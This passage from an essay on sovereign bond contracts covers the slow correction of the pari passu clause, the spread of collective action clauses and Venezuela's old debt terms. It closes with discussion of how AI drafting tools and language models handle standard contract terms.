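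West also defends some of the ugly wording that scholars ridicule. Lawyers can seldom rewrite a clause from scratch mid-deal, so they patch it. The patched clause can be nearly unreadable and still reflect a sensible bargain. An AI tool that replaced it with a cleaner standard version might remove a protection that a party had negotiated.

His two campaigns suggest that finding a fault is often easier than getting lawyers to fix it. Lawyers could read about the damages clause starting in 2008 and the No Recourse clause starting in 2011, but most of the improvement came when they saw respected colleagues making the change. An AI tool that flags a fault for one lawyer works like another article. If many lawyers' tools flagged the same fault and offered the same replacement, the effect could be closer to that of the 2012 meetings.

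### How AI drafting could affect each cause

None of these studies tested AI drafting, so the effects in the table are inferences from how each cause works.

| Cause | Likely effect of AI drafting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting cost | Weakens it | AI makes it cheaper to find a fault and write a replacement. This should help most with simple mistakes and with clients who can't afford much legal work. |
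| Network benefits | Mostly leaves them alone | Court rulings on the old clause, and investors' familiarity with it, keep their value however cheap a new clause is. Tools that offered everyone the same replacement could help users switch together. |
| Lawyers' and bankers' short-term incentives | Mostly leaves them alone | The people who complete the deal still don't pay for faults that appear years later. |
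| Fear of looking weak | Strengthens it | Review software makes unusual terms more visible to the other side. |
| Herding | Strengthens it in most cases | Software makes the common clause easier to identify and safer to choose. A provider that improved a popular default could turn herding to good use. |
| Bargaining from earlier deals | Strengthens it, unless AI can price the terms | Market-comparison tools give each side more precedents to cite. Reliable prices would let the parties trade terms for money instead. |

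## How slowly the pari passu clause was corrected

Most of these causes were present in the government bond market in September 2000, when a court in Brussels gave the familiar pari passu clause a meaning that few people in the market accepted. Lawyers could have dealt with the problem by changing a few words, but meaningful revisions didn't begin to appear until late 2014.

Pari passu is Latin for "in equal step", and the clause is a promise that a bond ranks equally with the issuer's other debts of the same class. The promise is useful when a company goes bankrupt, because creditors of equal rank then share the proceeds from its assets in proportion to their claims. But nobody can liquidate a country, and Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati (2010) write in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu* that no one really knows what the clause means in a government bond, and that eminent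 lawyers had long admitted this.

The clause has two main readings. Under equal legal ranking, the government promises only that it won't pass a law putting this bond behind its other debts. Under proportionate payment, a government that pays one creditor must also pay every creditor of equal rank in the same proportion. The law professor Andreas Lowenfeld defended proportionate payment in the Brussels case with an example quoted in *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*. A borrower owes three lenders, Tom, Dick and Harry, a total of $50,000 and has only $30,000. On Lowenfeld's reading, the borrower can't pay Tom and Dick in full and leave Harry whatever remains, and each lender should get 60% of his claim.

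That sounds fair, but its effect changes once most creditors have agreed to accept less. Suppose a government owes 100 creditors $1 million each and can't pay. It offers each a new bond worth $300,000, and 99 accept. The last, a holdout creditor, refuses and demands the full $1 million. Under equal legal ranking, the government can pay the 99 and ignore the holdout, who may win a lawsuit but will find few government assets abroad to seize.

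Under proportionate payment, the government can't pay the 99 everything it now owes them unless it also pays the holdout everything. A court can enforce this by forbidding banks to pass the money on. The government must then either pay the holdout $1 million or default on $29.7 million of new bonds, so it will probably pay. The other creditors will see that the holdout got more than three times as much as each of them did, and fewer of them will accept the next offer.

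### From Brussels to New York

The Brussels case followed this pattern. Peru agreed a restructuring with many of its creditors in 1996, but the hedge fund Elliott Associates, which had bought Peruvian debt at a steep discount, refused to take part. On 26 September 2000, after hearing only Elliott's side, the court barred the clearing house Euroclear from passing Peru's money to the creditors who had accepted. Peru settled to avoid a default, and Elliott made a large profit.

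Elliott used the same argument against Argentina, which had defaulted in 2001. Argentina offered its creditors new bonds in 2005 and 2010 at 25 to 29 cents on the dollar, and 91% accepted, according to National Law Review. To discourage holdouts, it also passed a "Lock Law" that prohibited payment to them. Elliott's usual remedies achieved little. In 2012 it had an Argentine navy training ship seized in Ghana, but Argentina soon got the ship back.

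The pari passu clause was far more effective. On 7 December 2011 a federal judge in New York ruled for NML Capital, the Elliott fund that had brought the case. The resulting injunction prevented Argentina from paying the creditors who had accepted its offers unless it paid the holdouts in full. Kedgley-Foot (2017), in *Sovereign Debt Restructurings*, explains that the order also covered the banks and clearing houses that handle bond payments. Argentina tried to find a way to pay without them but failed. An appeals court upheld the ruling in October 2012, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2014. Argentina settled in April 2016. Elliott received about $2.4 billion, thought to be three or four times the principal of its bonds.

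The wording of Argentina's clause seemed to matter, because it ranked the bonds equally "in right of payment" and the courts gave weight to the word "payment". Credit Slips' *Argentina’s (not so) unusual pari passu clause* (2012) pointed out that Argentina's version was not unique, so other countries had reason to worry.

### What the lawyers said

After the Brussels ruling, Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott studied why lawyers kept using a clause that most of them thought the court had misread. Their project included interviews with more than 200 government-debt lawyers in New York, London, Frankfurt and Paris. They report in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013) that nobody had tried to clarify the clause in over 90% of the contracts issued after the ruling.

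The book's title comes from a lawyer whose firm had spent heavily on contract software. A junior colleague entered the type of bond, the type of issuer and which side the firm represented, and had a contract in three and a half minutes. The lawyer called this the future of contracting.

*Variation in Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) lists four main reasons the lawyers gave for leaving the clause alone. Some feared how investors would react to the first country that changed its wording. Some expected a higher court to correct the mistake. Others worried that a court might take a new clause as evidence that the one in old bonds meant something different. The fourth reason was the short-term incentives of officials and bankers.

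Gulati and Scott interviewed about two dozen of the most senior lawyers over six years. When asked about the present, nearly all of them talked about the clause's origins instead. The most popular story was that nineteenth-century lenders wanted to stop governments from reserving customs duties or other revenue for rival creditors. In another, the clause was left over from company bonds, which lawyers had copied in the 1980s and 1990s. One lawyer compared the search for its origin to the search for the Holy Grail.

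Gulati and Scott blame the business model of large law firms, which need a high volume of deals and so have little reason to stop to fix a form. That is plausible, but interviews are an uncertain guide to what lawyers do. Weidemaier and his co-authors compared lawyers' stories about the clause with government debt contracts spanning almost 200 years and concluded that none fully explained it. They also found that lawyers tailored their contracts more often, and understood the language better, than claims of blind copying suggested.

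### Four versions of one clause

*Variation in Boilerplate* has the best figures on when the wording changed. The study covers 829 bond offerings by 92 governments between June 2011 and December 2016. Choi and his co-authors focused on the 691 offerings under foreign law, because a government can defeat holdouts in domestic bonds by changing its own law.

Choi and colleagues sorted the clauses into four versions. In the oldest, the bonds simply rank equally with other debt. The payment version, which Argentina used, adds words such as "in right of payment". A rare third version explicitly requires proportionate payment. The mandatory-law version adds an exception for mandatory provisions of law, so the government could pass a law forbidding payment to holdouts. They rated this version the safest of the four for a government facing holdouts.

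| Year | Offerings | Rank equally | Payment version | Mandatory-law version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, from June | 53 | 23% | 30% | 47% |
| 2012 | 133 | 26% | 25% | 47% |
| 2013 | 131 | 18% | 34% | 47% |
| 2014 | 131 | 26% | 31% | 41% |
| 2015 | 122 | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| 2016 | 121 | 69% | 8% | 21% |

The payment version became more common in 2013, the year after the appeals court upheld the ruling against Argentina. Different countries borrow in different years, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that anyone switched to it, but the payment version wasn't disappearing.

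October 2014 was the turning point. Before then, 21% of 426 offerings used the oldest version of the clause, and only four of 58 governments had changed their core wording. From October 2014 onwards, 58% of 265 offerings used the oldest version, and 24 governments that had started with another version changed their core wording.

Some governments had taken a smaller step earlier. Of the 21 that started with the payment version, five began warning investors that courts might misread the clause, which shows they knew about the problem, and four added a statement of what they understood the clause to mean. Countries that had recently defaulted were more likely to take such steps, though that estimate is based on at most 16 changes.

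The figures also support the lawyers' concern about old bonds. Before October 2014, governments that had issued no bonds in the previous few years used the payment version in 13.5% of their offerings, compared with 33% for governments with a recent history of borrowing. Afterwards the difference largely disappeared.

In October 2014, leading lawyers met at Columbia Law School, government debt managers attended sessions at the World Bank and International Monetary Fund (IMF) annual meeting, and a small group of New York lawyers met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to agree on a plan. The International Capital Market Association had published model wording that August as part of a wider package. The timing suggests that lawyers needed assurance that others would move with them. But the Supreme Court had refused to hear Argentina's appeal only four months earlier, so lawyers may instead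 have been waiting to see whether it would correct the ruling. The figures can't separate these two explanations. Two of the study's authors also organised the Columbia meeting, so they may have helped to end the delay they were studying.

### A clause without a meaning

In *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (2017), Choi, Gulati and Scott argue that the clause was unusually hard to fix because it had lost its meaning. They describe two ways this happens. In rote use, lawyers repeat a term so often that nobody asks what it is for. In encrustation, they add legal jargon to it over the years, and the additions look as if they were meant to change something. The result is a "contractual black hole", a term that no longer has a shared meaning and whose wording varies at random.

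A court may then read a purpose into a variation that had none. New York courts generally assume that experienced parties choose their words deliberately, so the judges had reason to give the word "payment" some effect. The other side has trouble disproving that reading because no one can show what the clause was supposed to mean. Lawyers also have no obvious replacement to agree on.

Choi and colleagues tested whether the variations were random. If governments had chosen their versions deliberately, those with the payment version should have added words to restore the level of risk they wanted, and the others should have changed nothing. Instead, governments that had used different versions switched to the oldest one. Twelve of the 21 that had used the mandatory-law version dropped the exception, which left them more exposed to holdouts.

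This is good evidence that few governments were attached to their own wording. It is weaker evidence that the differences never meant anything, because a government might give up a clause it had chosen deliberately to match a new market standard. The IMF was also publishing progress reports on adoption of the recommended wording. Choi and colleagues doubt that IMF pressure explains the shift, since 22 of the 24 governments took steps against holdouts beyond those the IMF had asked for. Those steps suggest that governments wanted protection, but don't explain why some gave up the safest version of the clause.

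The new drafting often went beyond deleting a word. *Boilerplate and Contract Interpretation* (2017) describes how revised clauses expressly rejected the proportionate-payment reading.

### Was the clause misread?

The economic historian Marc Flandreau disputes the claim that proportionate payment was a modern invention. In *Pari Passu Lost and Found* (2022), he argues from archival research that the London Stock Exchange acted as a kind of bankruptcy court for governments in the nineteenth century. Under its rules, a creditor who did not receive a proportionate share could interfere with a government's settlement of its debts. Flandreau says skilled drafters knew this and wrote pari passu clauses to take advantage of it.

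Gulati and Scott had traced the clause to an 1872 Bolivian bond arranged by George Earl Church, an American soldier, but could not work out what the parties meant by it. Flandreau criticises their search as too narrow. By their own account, they collected examples by searching old financial archives haphazardly, and they found 17 from before 1919.

If Flandreau is right, the judges in Brussels and New York came close to a meaning the clause once had. But the exchange's system had been forgotten by the time the disputed bonds were written, so its rules are weak evidence of what the modern parties intended. Flandreau's history also doesn't explain the delay, because lawyers who believed the courts were wrong had the same reason to rewrite the clause whatever it meant in 1872.

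### Was the delay costly?

The delay was 14 years counted from the Brussels ruling, nearly three years from the first New York ruling and about four months from the Supreme Court's refusal. Douglas Baird, a law professor at the University of Chicago, prefers the last starting point and suggests in *Pari Passu Clauses and the Skeuomorph Problem in Contract Law* (2017) that the real puzzle may be how quickly the change came.

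Baird argues that the clause matters only after a default, and investors already struggle to estimate the chance of default. The rating agency S&P rates government debt only on that chance, not on how much creditors would recover. Baird compares bond buyers to grain traders, who pay one price for all corn of the same grade although some batches contain more broken kernels. Standard goods are easier to compare, so buyers may not want a clause that differs from the standard, even if it is better.

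Keeping the clause could be sensible for each government and still be wasteful overall, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government issues a $1 billion bond with a 5% chance of default. If it defaults, there is a 10% chance that a holdout will use the clause and cause $200 million of losses, so the expected loss is $1 million. If investors wanted an extra 0.02 percentage points of interest for an unfamiliar clause, switching would cost the government $200,000 a year, or $2 million over ten years. That is more than the expected loss, so the government would keep the old wording. Across 400 such bonds, though, the expected losses come to $400 million. If all the governments switched together, the new clause would soon be familiar and investors would no longer want the extra interest.

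Nobody knows whether investors would have charged a government for changing the clause. Choi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) write in *Obscure contract terms* that the price effect of small differences in pari passu wording has "proved elusive". Either the effect is tiny, or investors don't read the clause until a default is near. Either way, a government would have earned little by fixing the clause, but it probably had little to fear from investors, so the lawyers' worry about moving first may have been exaggerated.

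The delay in revising the clause left a risk in bonds issued later, including trillions of dollars' worth issued between the New York rulings and late 2014. Elliott's $2.4 billion is a poor measure of the harm from the delay, because Argentina defaulted in 2001 and even a prompt revision after Brussels would have come too late for most of the bonds in dispute. The risk shrank somewhat in December 2016, when the same New York judge explained that the injunction had depended partly on Argentina's misconduct and not only on the contract's wording. This partly vindicated the lawyers who had waited for a court to correct the ruling, though they had to wait five years.

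Waiting to change the clause seems defensible while the only precedent was the Brussels order, which was preliminary and made without hearing Peru. It is much harder to defend after October 2012, when a leading commercial court upheld the same reading, and especially after 2013, when that court pointed out that governments were free to draft different clauses.

The next correction may be faster. Bernstein (2017), in *Black Hole Apparitions*, points to American trade associations, which struggled to agree on their first standard rules but then revised them much more easily. The textile industry's first set took 18 years. The silk traders' first set took seven, but a 1921 amendment took one year and another in 1924 took months. Bernstein also sees some good in the New York decision, because lawyers who know that a court may give effect to every small edit have a reason to stop making pointless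 ones.

### What AI drafting would have changed

The cost of drafting can't explain this delay. The repair took a few words, and at least one firm's software was already producing whole contracts in minutes. The Argentine case was also well publicized, with more than a hundred articles and blog posts in the Financial Times alone. The same market started using collective action clauses, which let a stated majority of holders change payment terms for all of them, about two and a half years after the Brussels ruling. It did this before it corrected the pari passu clause, even though collective action clauses needed pages of complicated voting rules.

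A language model would therefore have removed an obstacle that was already small. Baird notes that legal experts thought the risk was low even after two lower-court decisions, so a model that forecast the appeals better might have persuaded some lawyers to act sooner. It could also have shown each government which version of the clause its bonds contained. But neither would have settled how a court would read the old bonds after the wording of new bonds changed.

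A model trained in 2010 and asked simply to write a bond would probably have reproduced one of the existing versions of the clause, because so few contracts had clarified it. The 2011 figures suggest that it would have chosen the mandatory-law version, which was the most common. The version that the market later adopted was the least common of the main three. Sharpening at the strength used in the toy model (a = 1.5) would have cut that version's share from 23% to 18% in one round and raised the mandatory-law version's share from 47% to 54%. The market would have become more uniform, but around the mandatory-law version. On Choi and colleagues' ranking, that version would have protected governments from holdouts better than the one they eventually chose, though creditors might have objected to it.

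AI could also increase meaningless variation in contracts. Bernstein expected black holes to become more common as software made it easy to assemble contracts from slightly different standard terms. A model that rewords standard clauses could add more stray phrases like "in right of payment".

Training data would also have been slow to reflect the correction. By 2016, 69% of new offerings used the oldest version. But across all 691 offerings since 2011, the mandatory-law version was still the most common, at 39% against 35%. A model trained on all of them at the end of 2016 would have had more examples of the mandatory-law version than of any other, two years after the market began to abandon it.

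## How the sovereign bond market replaced its voting rules

While the pari passu clause went uncorrected, the same lawyers replaced a more important part of the same contracts, the rule on who can change a bond's payment terms (the amount owed, the interest, the currency and the payment dates). Governments borrowing under New York law adopted a new rule in 2003 and a stronger one from late 2014. Each time, most new bonds had the new version within three years.

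Before 2003, most New York-law government bonds required every holder's consent to change the payment terms. Makoff and Kahn (2015), in *Sovereign Bond Contract Reform*, trace the rule to company bonds. The Trust Indenture Act, which Congress passed in 1939 after a wave of corporate defaults, doesn't let bondholders change payment terms by majority vote. The Act exempts government bonds, but lawyers used the same rule in them anyway. The rule makes more sense for a company, because a bankruptcy court can reduce the company's debts if the bondholders can't agree, while no court can do that for a country.

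A better clause was already in use in London, where English-law bonds typically let a large majority of holders change the payment terms for everyone. The New York rule did little harm as long as governments borrowed mainly from banks. But in the early 1990s banks turned more than $100 billion of troubled government loans into bonds and sold them to investors around the world, who were much harder to get to agree.

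A collective action clause replaces unanimity with a vote that binds every holder, including the ones who voted no or never replied.

### One vote under different rules

Suppose a government owes $1 billion on three series of bonds, each with its own interest rate and due date. Series A is $600 million, B is $300 million and C is $100 million. The government offers to swap them for new bonds worth less. In A and B, holders of 95% of the debt vote yes and the rest never reply. A hedge fund has bought part of series C and votes no, while everyone else in C votes yes.

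The table shows the result for two sizes of stake. It uses the standard thresholds, which are percentages of all outstanding debt, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

| Rule | Support needed | Fund owns $40 million of C | Fund owns $55 million of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every holder | Fund escapes | Fund escapes |
| Series-by-series | 75% of each series | 60% of C says yes, so the fund escapes | 45% of C says yes, so the fund escapes |
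| Two-limb | Two-thirds of the total and half of each series | 91.5% of the total and 60% of C say yes, so the vote binds the fund | 90% of the total but only 45% of C say yes, so the fund escapes |
| Single-limb | 75% of the total | 91.5% says yes, so the vote binds the fund | 90% says yes, so the vote binds the fund |

Under single-limb voting, the fund couldn't block the restructuring even by buying all of series C. It would need more than $205 million of bonds to bring the missing votes above 25%, counting the $45 million whose holders never replied.

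Makoff and Kahn consider a larger case, a country with $3.5 billion of debt in 20 series, the smallest of them $75 million. Blocking a series-by-series vote takes $18.8 million of the smallest series, and a two-limb vote takes $37.6 million. Blocking a single-limb vote takes $878.5 million, which is more than most funds could risk on one country.

Single-limb voting has a drawback for the government. The clause requires the government to offer every holder the same new bonds, or the same menu of them, to protect minority bondholders. Suppose series C falls due next year and trades at 60 cents on the dollar, while series A has 25 years to run and trades at 40 cents. If every holder received a new bond worth 50 cents, holders of C would lose ten cents and holders of A would gain ten. A two-limb vote lets the government offer each series different terms.

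### The first switch

The United States and the IMF had paid for a large rescue of Mexico after its 1994 crisis, so officials had reason to want bonds that were easier to restructure. A working group of the G10, a forum of rich countries, discussed collective action clauses in a 1996 report, but New York lawyers kept the unanimity rule.

In 2000 Ecuador found a way around the unanimity rule, which protected only the payment terms. A smaller majority could change the others, so Ecuador asked holders to vote to remove protections from their old bonds as they exchanged them for new ones. These votes, called exit consents, would leave a holdout with a bond that was harder to sell or enforce. Weidemaier and Gulati (2017), in *Marblegate and the Use of Exit Consents to Restructure (Venezuelan) Sovereign Debt*, credit the idea to the lawyer Lee Buchheit, who took it from American corporate practice.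 Exit consents meant that unanimity protected investors less than they had thought, so they had less to lose by giving it up.

Argentina's default in 2001 added to the pressure, and late that year a senior IMF official, Anne Krueger, proposed a bankruptcy procedure for countries. Many investors disliked that idea more than a voting clause. In June 2002 six associations of investors and financial institutions endorsed collective action clauses. Mexico sold $1 billion of bonds with such a clause in February 2003, and other large borrowers soon followed.

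*Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts*, by Stephen Choi and Gulati, examines government bonds issued from 1995 to early 2004. It found no significant shift in the terms right after Ecuador's exchange. The large shift came after a lull, and borrowers' law firms that handled many government bonds drove it. Choi and Gulati suggest that governments and investors first had to learn how useful a less-than-unanimous vote would be to them.

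The delay is good evidence that the shock alone wasn't enough. The evidence about law firms is harder to interpret, because officials also had the most reason to lobby the firms with the most government clients. Such a firm may have spread a decision that its clients had already made under pressure from Washington.

### The second switch

The 2003 clauses counted votes one series at a time, and Greece's 2012 restructuring showed the weakness of that method. Most of the debt Greece needed to restructure, €177 billion, was under Greek law, so parliament passed an act that put all those bonds to a single vote that bound every holder. Another 36 bonds were under English law, which Greece couldn't change, and votes failed in about half of them. Greece repaid holdouts in its foreign-law bonds in full, a total of €6.4 billion, while the creditors who took part lost 59% to 65% of the value of their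 bonds.

Euro area governments responded with a law that has required them since January 2013 to include a two-limb clause in new bonds that run for more than a year. The requirement made adoption automatic, but it also made the clause slow to revise. A 2021 treaty amendment would introduce single-limb voting, but every member state has to ratify it, and Italy's lower house rejected it in December 2023.

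For everyone else, the US Treasury convened a working group of officials, borrowers, investors and lawyers in 2013, while the Argentine litigation over the pari passu clause was moving through the New York courts. ICMA, the bond market's trade association, published the resulting model clauses in August 2014. They offered all three kinds of vote and included a corrected pari passu clause. The IMF's board endorsed their main features that October, and the G20 asked the IMF to promote them and report on their use.

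Lawyers could paste the text almost directly into a contract. The English-law version in ICMA's *Standard Aggregated Collective Action Clauses* (2015) even specifies how much notice of a meeting bondholders must get (21 to 45 days). In November 2014, Mexico was again among the first to use the new clauses under New York law.

The long-delayed pari passu correction spread widely once it was part of this larger reform package. According to the IMF's *Fourth Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (2019), 82% of government bonds sold abroad between October 2014 and October 2018 had both the new voting clause and the corrected pari passu clause. Only 5% had the pari passu correction alone.

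### New bonds and old bonds

The IMF has measured the share of new bonds and the share of all outstanding bonds that include the new voting clauses. Both shares are by value and exclude the euro area. The latest figures come from the IMF's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025). The last column is a simple calculation for comparison.

| Date | Share of new bonds | Share of outstanding bonds | Expected share if every bond lasted ten years |
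|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 87% (since October 2014) | 27% | 26% |
| October 2018 | 88% (since October 2014) | 39% | 36% |
| June 2020 | no figure | about 50% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 98% (since June 2020) | about 79% | 93% |

Old bonds keep their old terms until they mature or the government exchanges them. Suppose total debt stays constant and every bond lasts ten years, so a tenth of the debt falls due each year and governments replace it with new bonds. If 88% of those have the new clause, its share of outstanding debt rises by 8.8 percentage points a year. After three years it is only 26%, even though nearly every lawyer has already switched. (The calculation uses 98% for bonds issued after June 2020.)

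This calculation is close to the real figures up to 2020, so the slow change in the outstanding debt probably had little to do with resistance to the clause. Its estimate for 2025 is too high because many bonds last for 20 or 30 years. According to the IMF's count, about half of the remaining old bonds will still be outstanding in 2035. They make up roughly a tenth of today's total.

The figures for new bonds also slightly overstate adoption of the reform. The IMF leaves out additional sales of an existing bond, and sales under programmes that governments set up before October 2014. Gelpern explains that a government typically settles its non-financial terms once and then sells bonds under the same master contract for years. A country can therefore raise new money on old terms without the sale being counted.

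A government could speed up the change by offering to exchange its old bonds for ones with the new voting rules. Makoff and Kahn wanted the G20 to organise such exchanges, and warned in 2015 that replacing the old debt could otherwise take more than a decade. The IMF found very little interest among governments, apparently because of the cost.

### How the clauses have worked

Argentina and Ecuador tested aggregated voting in 2020, when Argentina restructured about $65 billion and Ecuador $17.4 billion. Holders of roughly 93% of the Argentine debt accepted, and the clauses raised the total to 99%. Neither country used the single-limb vote, and no other country had by late 2025. In *The Aggregation Dilemma*, Galli and Guibaud (2024) model the choice between voting methods and find that the best one depends on how much bondholders differ, both within and between series, and on the size of each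 series.

Argentina also found tactics that the drafters hadn't intended. *Sovereign Debt Restructuring*, by Khosa, Kissner and Newton, describes two. With "re-designation", the government counts the votes first and then decides which series to include in the pool. In the earlier example, it could drop series C after seeing the fund's vote and still bind everyone in A and B. With "Pacman", it restructures the willing series first, then holds another vote in which those holders help outvote the ones who refused. Bondholders objected strongly, and Argentina agreed to limit both tactics in its new bonds, which meant changing model text that was only six years old.

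Between 2020 and 2025, Suriname, Zambia, Ghana, Ukraine and Sri Lanka all restructured bonds with the help of these clauses. Support ranged from 92% in one Zambian series to nearly 99% across 12 Ghanaian ones. The only holdout the IMF reports was in Sri Lanka, where Hamilton Reserve Bank owned about $250 million, or about a quarter, of a bond due in 2022. That bond's clause required 75% support, and the vote failed, as the series C vote did in the example. Hamilton had sued in 2022, but a New York judge repeatedly paused the case while Sri Lanka finished its restructuring.

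These results are encouraging, but it is hard to say how much the clauses contributed. Makoff and Kahn note that many earlier restructurings succeeded without them, through persuasion and exit consents. High support could mean that the clauses discouraged funds from holding out, or that most creditors would have accepted anyway. Restructurings also took longer, averaging 2.5 years in the eight cases since 2020, up from 1.1 years in the previous group. This was partly because the recent cases involved defaults, bank loans and loans from other governments, which the clauses don't cover.

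Some legislators want to change the law as well as the contracts. Bills in New York would create a restructuring procedure, cap what private creditors can recover, and restore a defence against creditors who buy debt to sue. A British bill would also cap recoveries. None had passed by September 2025, but bondholders had already reacted. Sri Lanka's new bonds let holders of 20% of each series demand a vote on moving the bonds from New York law to English law. Creditors can evidently change a term quickly when they want to.

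### Venezuela's old bonds

Venezuela is the clearest current example of the problem with old bonds. It started using collective action clauses in 2003. *The Venezuelan Collective Action Clauses*, an undated note from the Venezuelan law firm D'Empaire Reyna Abogados, reports them in $4.17 billion of the government's roughly $24 billion of foreign debt, or 17%. Later borrowing raised that share, but sanctions cut the country off from the bond market, and it stopped paying in 2017. It hasn't replaced its bonds with newer ones since then, and the old terms still apply even to those that have matured, because they remain unpaid.

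After US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, investors reexamined Venezuela's bond contracts. *Venezuela Debt Documents Contain Legacy Features That Could Complicate Future Restructuring*, by Abreu, Schatzberg and Cerullo, reports that most of the government's bonds have series-by-series clauses that require 75% support, or 85% in some cases. At 85%, a fund holding just over 15% of a series can block a deal. At least two bonds from the 1990s have no collective action clause. Bonds of the state oil company, PDVSA, require each holder's consent to any change in payment terms, according to Credit Slips' *Battle of the Bonds* (2017).

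Venezuela's interim government launched a restructuring on 13 May 2026. Shen (2026), in *Green Light, Red Tape*, puts the total debt at $150 billion to $200 billion, including about $92 billion of defaulted bonds. The restructuring would be the largest ever, according to Euronews' *Venezuela plans biggest debt restructuring ever* (2026). By October, one creditor group's holdings had grown to $22 billion (La República, *El bloque de acreedores de Venezuela crece hasta alcanzar los US$22.000 millones*, 2026). Even a group that large can't bind the holders of a series in which it owns little.

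Holdouts would also have assets to seize. Oxford Law Blogs' *How to Restructure Venezuela's Debt* (2018) estimates that oil brought in 95% of the country's foreign currency, much of it from sales to the United States.

But the old clauses are only part of the difficulty. Mark Weidemaier, who studies these contracts, told Abreu and colleagues that the bonds aren't exotic but "just older". Exit consents remain available, and a Credit Slips post questions whether the missing clauses in PDVSA's bonds matter as much as people assume. Much of the debt is arbitration awards, promissory notes and loans from China and Russia. Even a modern voting clause in every bond wouldn't bind those creditors.

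### What made the switches fast

People have credited the speed of these reforms to a shock, an agreed text, official coordination and a few leading law firms. All four were present in 2014, so we can't separate their effects by looking at that episode alone. Earlier failures and a later one are more informative.

| Proposed change | Shock | Agreed text | Official backing | Prominent first user | Result |
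|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pari passu correction, 2000–2013 | Yes | No | Little | No | Almost none |
| Collective action clauses in New York, 1996–2002 | From 2000 | English-law clauses to copy | Yes | No | Little change |
| Collective action clauses in New York, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mexico | Fast adoption |
| Aggregated clauses, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mexico | Fast adoption |
| Majority voting in loans, from 2022 | No single one | Yes | Yes | No | No known adoption |

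The last row covers bank loans to governments, which still require every lender's consent to change payment terms. IMF staff suggested majority voting for them in 2020. The British Treasury then convened an expert group, and trade associations published its model clauses in 2022. Three years later, market participants told the IMF that nobody had adopted them. The IMF suggests several possible reasons, including that no significant participant has gone first, that some loans have only one lender, and that lenders are reluctant to give up a veto.

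A good text with official support is evidently not enough. A prominent first user also seems to matter, probably because it removes the fear of looking weak. Few people would have taken a voting clause in Mexico's bonds as a sign that Mexico was about to default. Once those bonds had sold normally, other governments could see that investors weren't charging extra for the clause. The IMF has since found no visible price penalty for the newer clauses either. But the comparison rests on five cases, and official pressure contributed to Mexico's decision.

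Official pressure also countered the short-term incentives of the people who complete bond deals. The IMF and the US Treasury deal with one crisis after another, pay for rescues when countries can't restructure, and have influence over borrowers. Most contracts have no outsider with both a reason to fix a clause and the power to push for it.

The contrast with the pari passu clause also depends on which event we count from. The voting rule changed seven years after the G10 report, but less than three years after Ecuador's exchange. The second switch began about two and a half years after the Greek votes. That is quick for this market but slow for a change that nearly everyone with a stake in it had reason to want.

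### What AI drafting would supply

AI drafting tools could easily write a clause, but ICMA's was valuable because everyone used the same one. The tools would therefore have to insert its wording unchanged.

AI could also produce more shocks. Buchheit came up with exit consents by noticing that a corporate bond technique would work on government bonds, and a model trained on both kinds of contract might find other techniques that would transfer. Holdout funds could also use AI to look for weaknesses in the contracts. The lull that Choi and Gulati describe suggests that such discoveries would start change but not complete it.

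Official coordination has to come from people who have authority over borrowers or can lend them money. The closest AI equivalent to the law firms in Choi and Gulati's study would be the provider of a widely used drafting tool. The provider would still need a reason to change its default clause, and clients willing to be the first to use the new one.

AI should be more useful for finding old terms. Shen's team at Georgetown spent several months collecting and comparing the documents behind Venezuela's debts, and a language model could do much of the comparison quickly. It could also reduce the legal cost of a bond exchange, though the government would still have to pay bankers and perhaps offer bondholders an incentive to switch.

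Whether AI would have helped the new clause spread depends partly on which bonds it was trained on. In September 2017, the clause was in 27% of outstanding bonds but in 87% of those issued since October 2014. At the toy model's sharpening strength (a = 1.5), a tool trained on all outstanding bonds would have put the clause in only 18% of its drafts, compared with about 95% for a tool trained only on the recent bonds.

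## Whether language models favour the prevailing term

The estimates of 18% and 95% assumed that a model exaggerates whichever term is most common in its training data. Arbel and Hoffman's experiment of August 2026 provides the most direct evidence on whether models do this. They tested how well a reader could work out a missing term from the rest of a contract, as courts sometimes have to. They hid one clause in a real agreement, described a dispute that the clause would have settled, and asked people and language models which of four outcomes the parties had agreed to.

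### Predicting a hidden clause

The main study used three contracts from American court files, which models were unlikely to have seen in training. In one, a talent agency had booked a rapper who cancelled a show after a fall. The hidden clause let the agency keep its commission unless its gross negligence had caused the cancellation. In another, an injured worker accepted a $60,000 settlement without consulting his lawyers, and the hidden clause still entitled them to their full percentage. In the third, a manufacturer made 110,000 extra bottles because a drinks company had forecast needing them. The hidden clause made the drinks company pay for stock produced on a forecast, even without a signed order.

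Guessing would have scored 25%. The 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges 59%. Six models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The bottles contract shows how experience can mislead. The lawyers did worse on it than the public, and the models did no better than the public. Most of the lawyers who answered wrongly said the drinks company owed money only for signed orders, which is very likely the normal arrangement in the industry.

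Arbel and Hoffman then tested how much the models' answers depended on the contract itself and how much on prior assumptions about similar deals. When they withheld the contract and gave only its title, accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. It didn't fall for the bottles or the lawyers' fee, but it dropped almost to chance for the rapper's agreement. In another test, they rewrote each contract to favour the other side and kept the questions the same. Accuracy fell to 60%, and they call the models "excessively obstinate" in sticking to their predictions. However, they used a model to help with the rewriting, and a clumsy rewrite would also have lowered accuracy.

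They estimate that general expectations about deals account for about two-thirds of the models' success and the language of the particular contract for one-third.

### Where the models went wrong

Three contracts are too few to say much about contracts in general, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts from SEC filings, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. The six models scored between 84% and 92%, with an average of 87%. Companies filed 112 of the contracts after two of the models had finished training. Those two models did just as well on these 112, so memorisation can't explain their scores on those contracts.

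Accuracy depended heavily on the type of contract or clause.

| Type | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Promissory notes (written promises to repay a loan) | 98% |
| Securities and subscription agreements | 96% |
| Credit facilities | 95% |
| Employment agreements | 76% |
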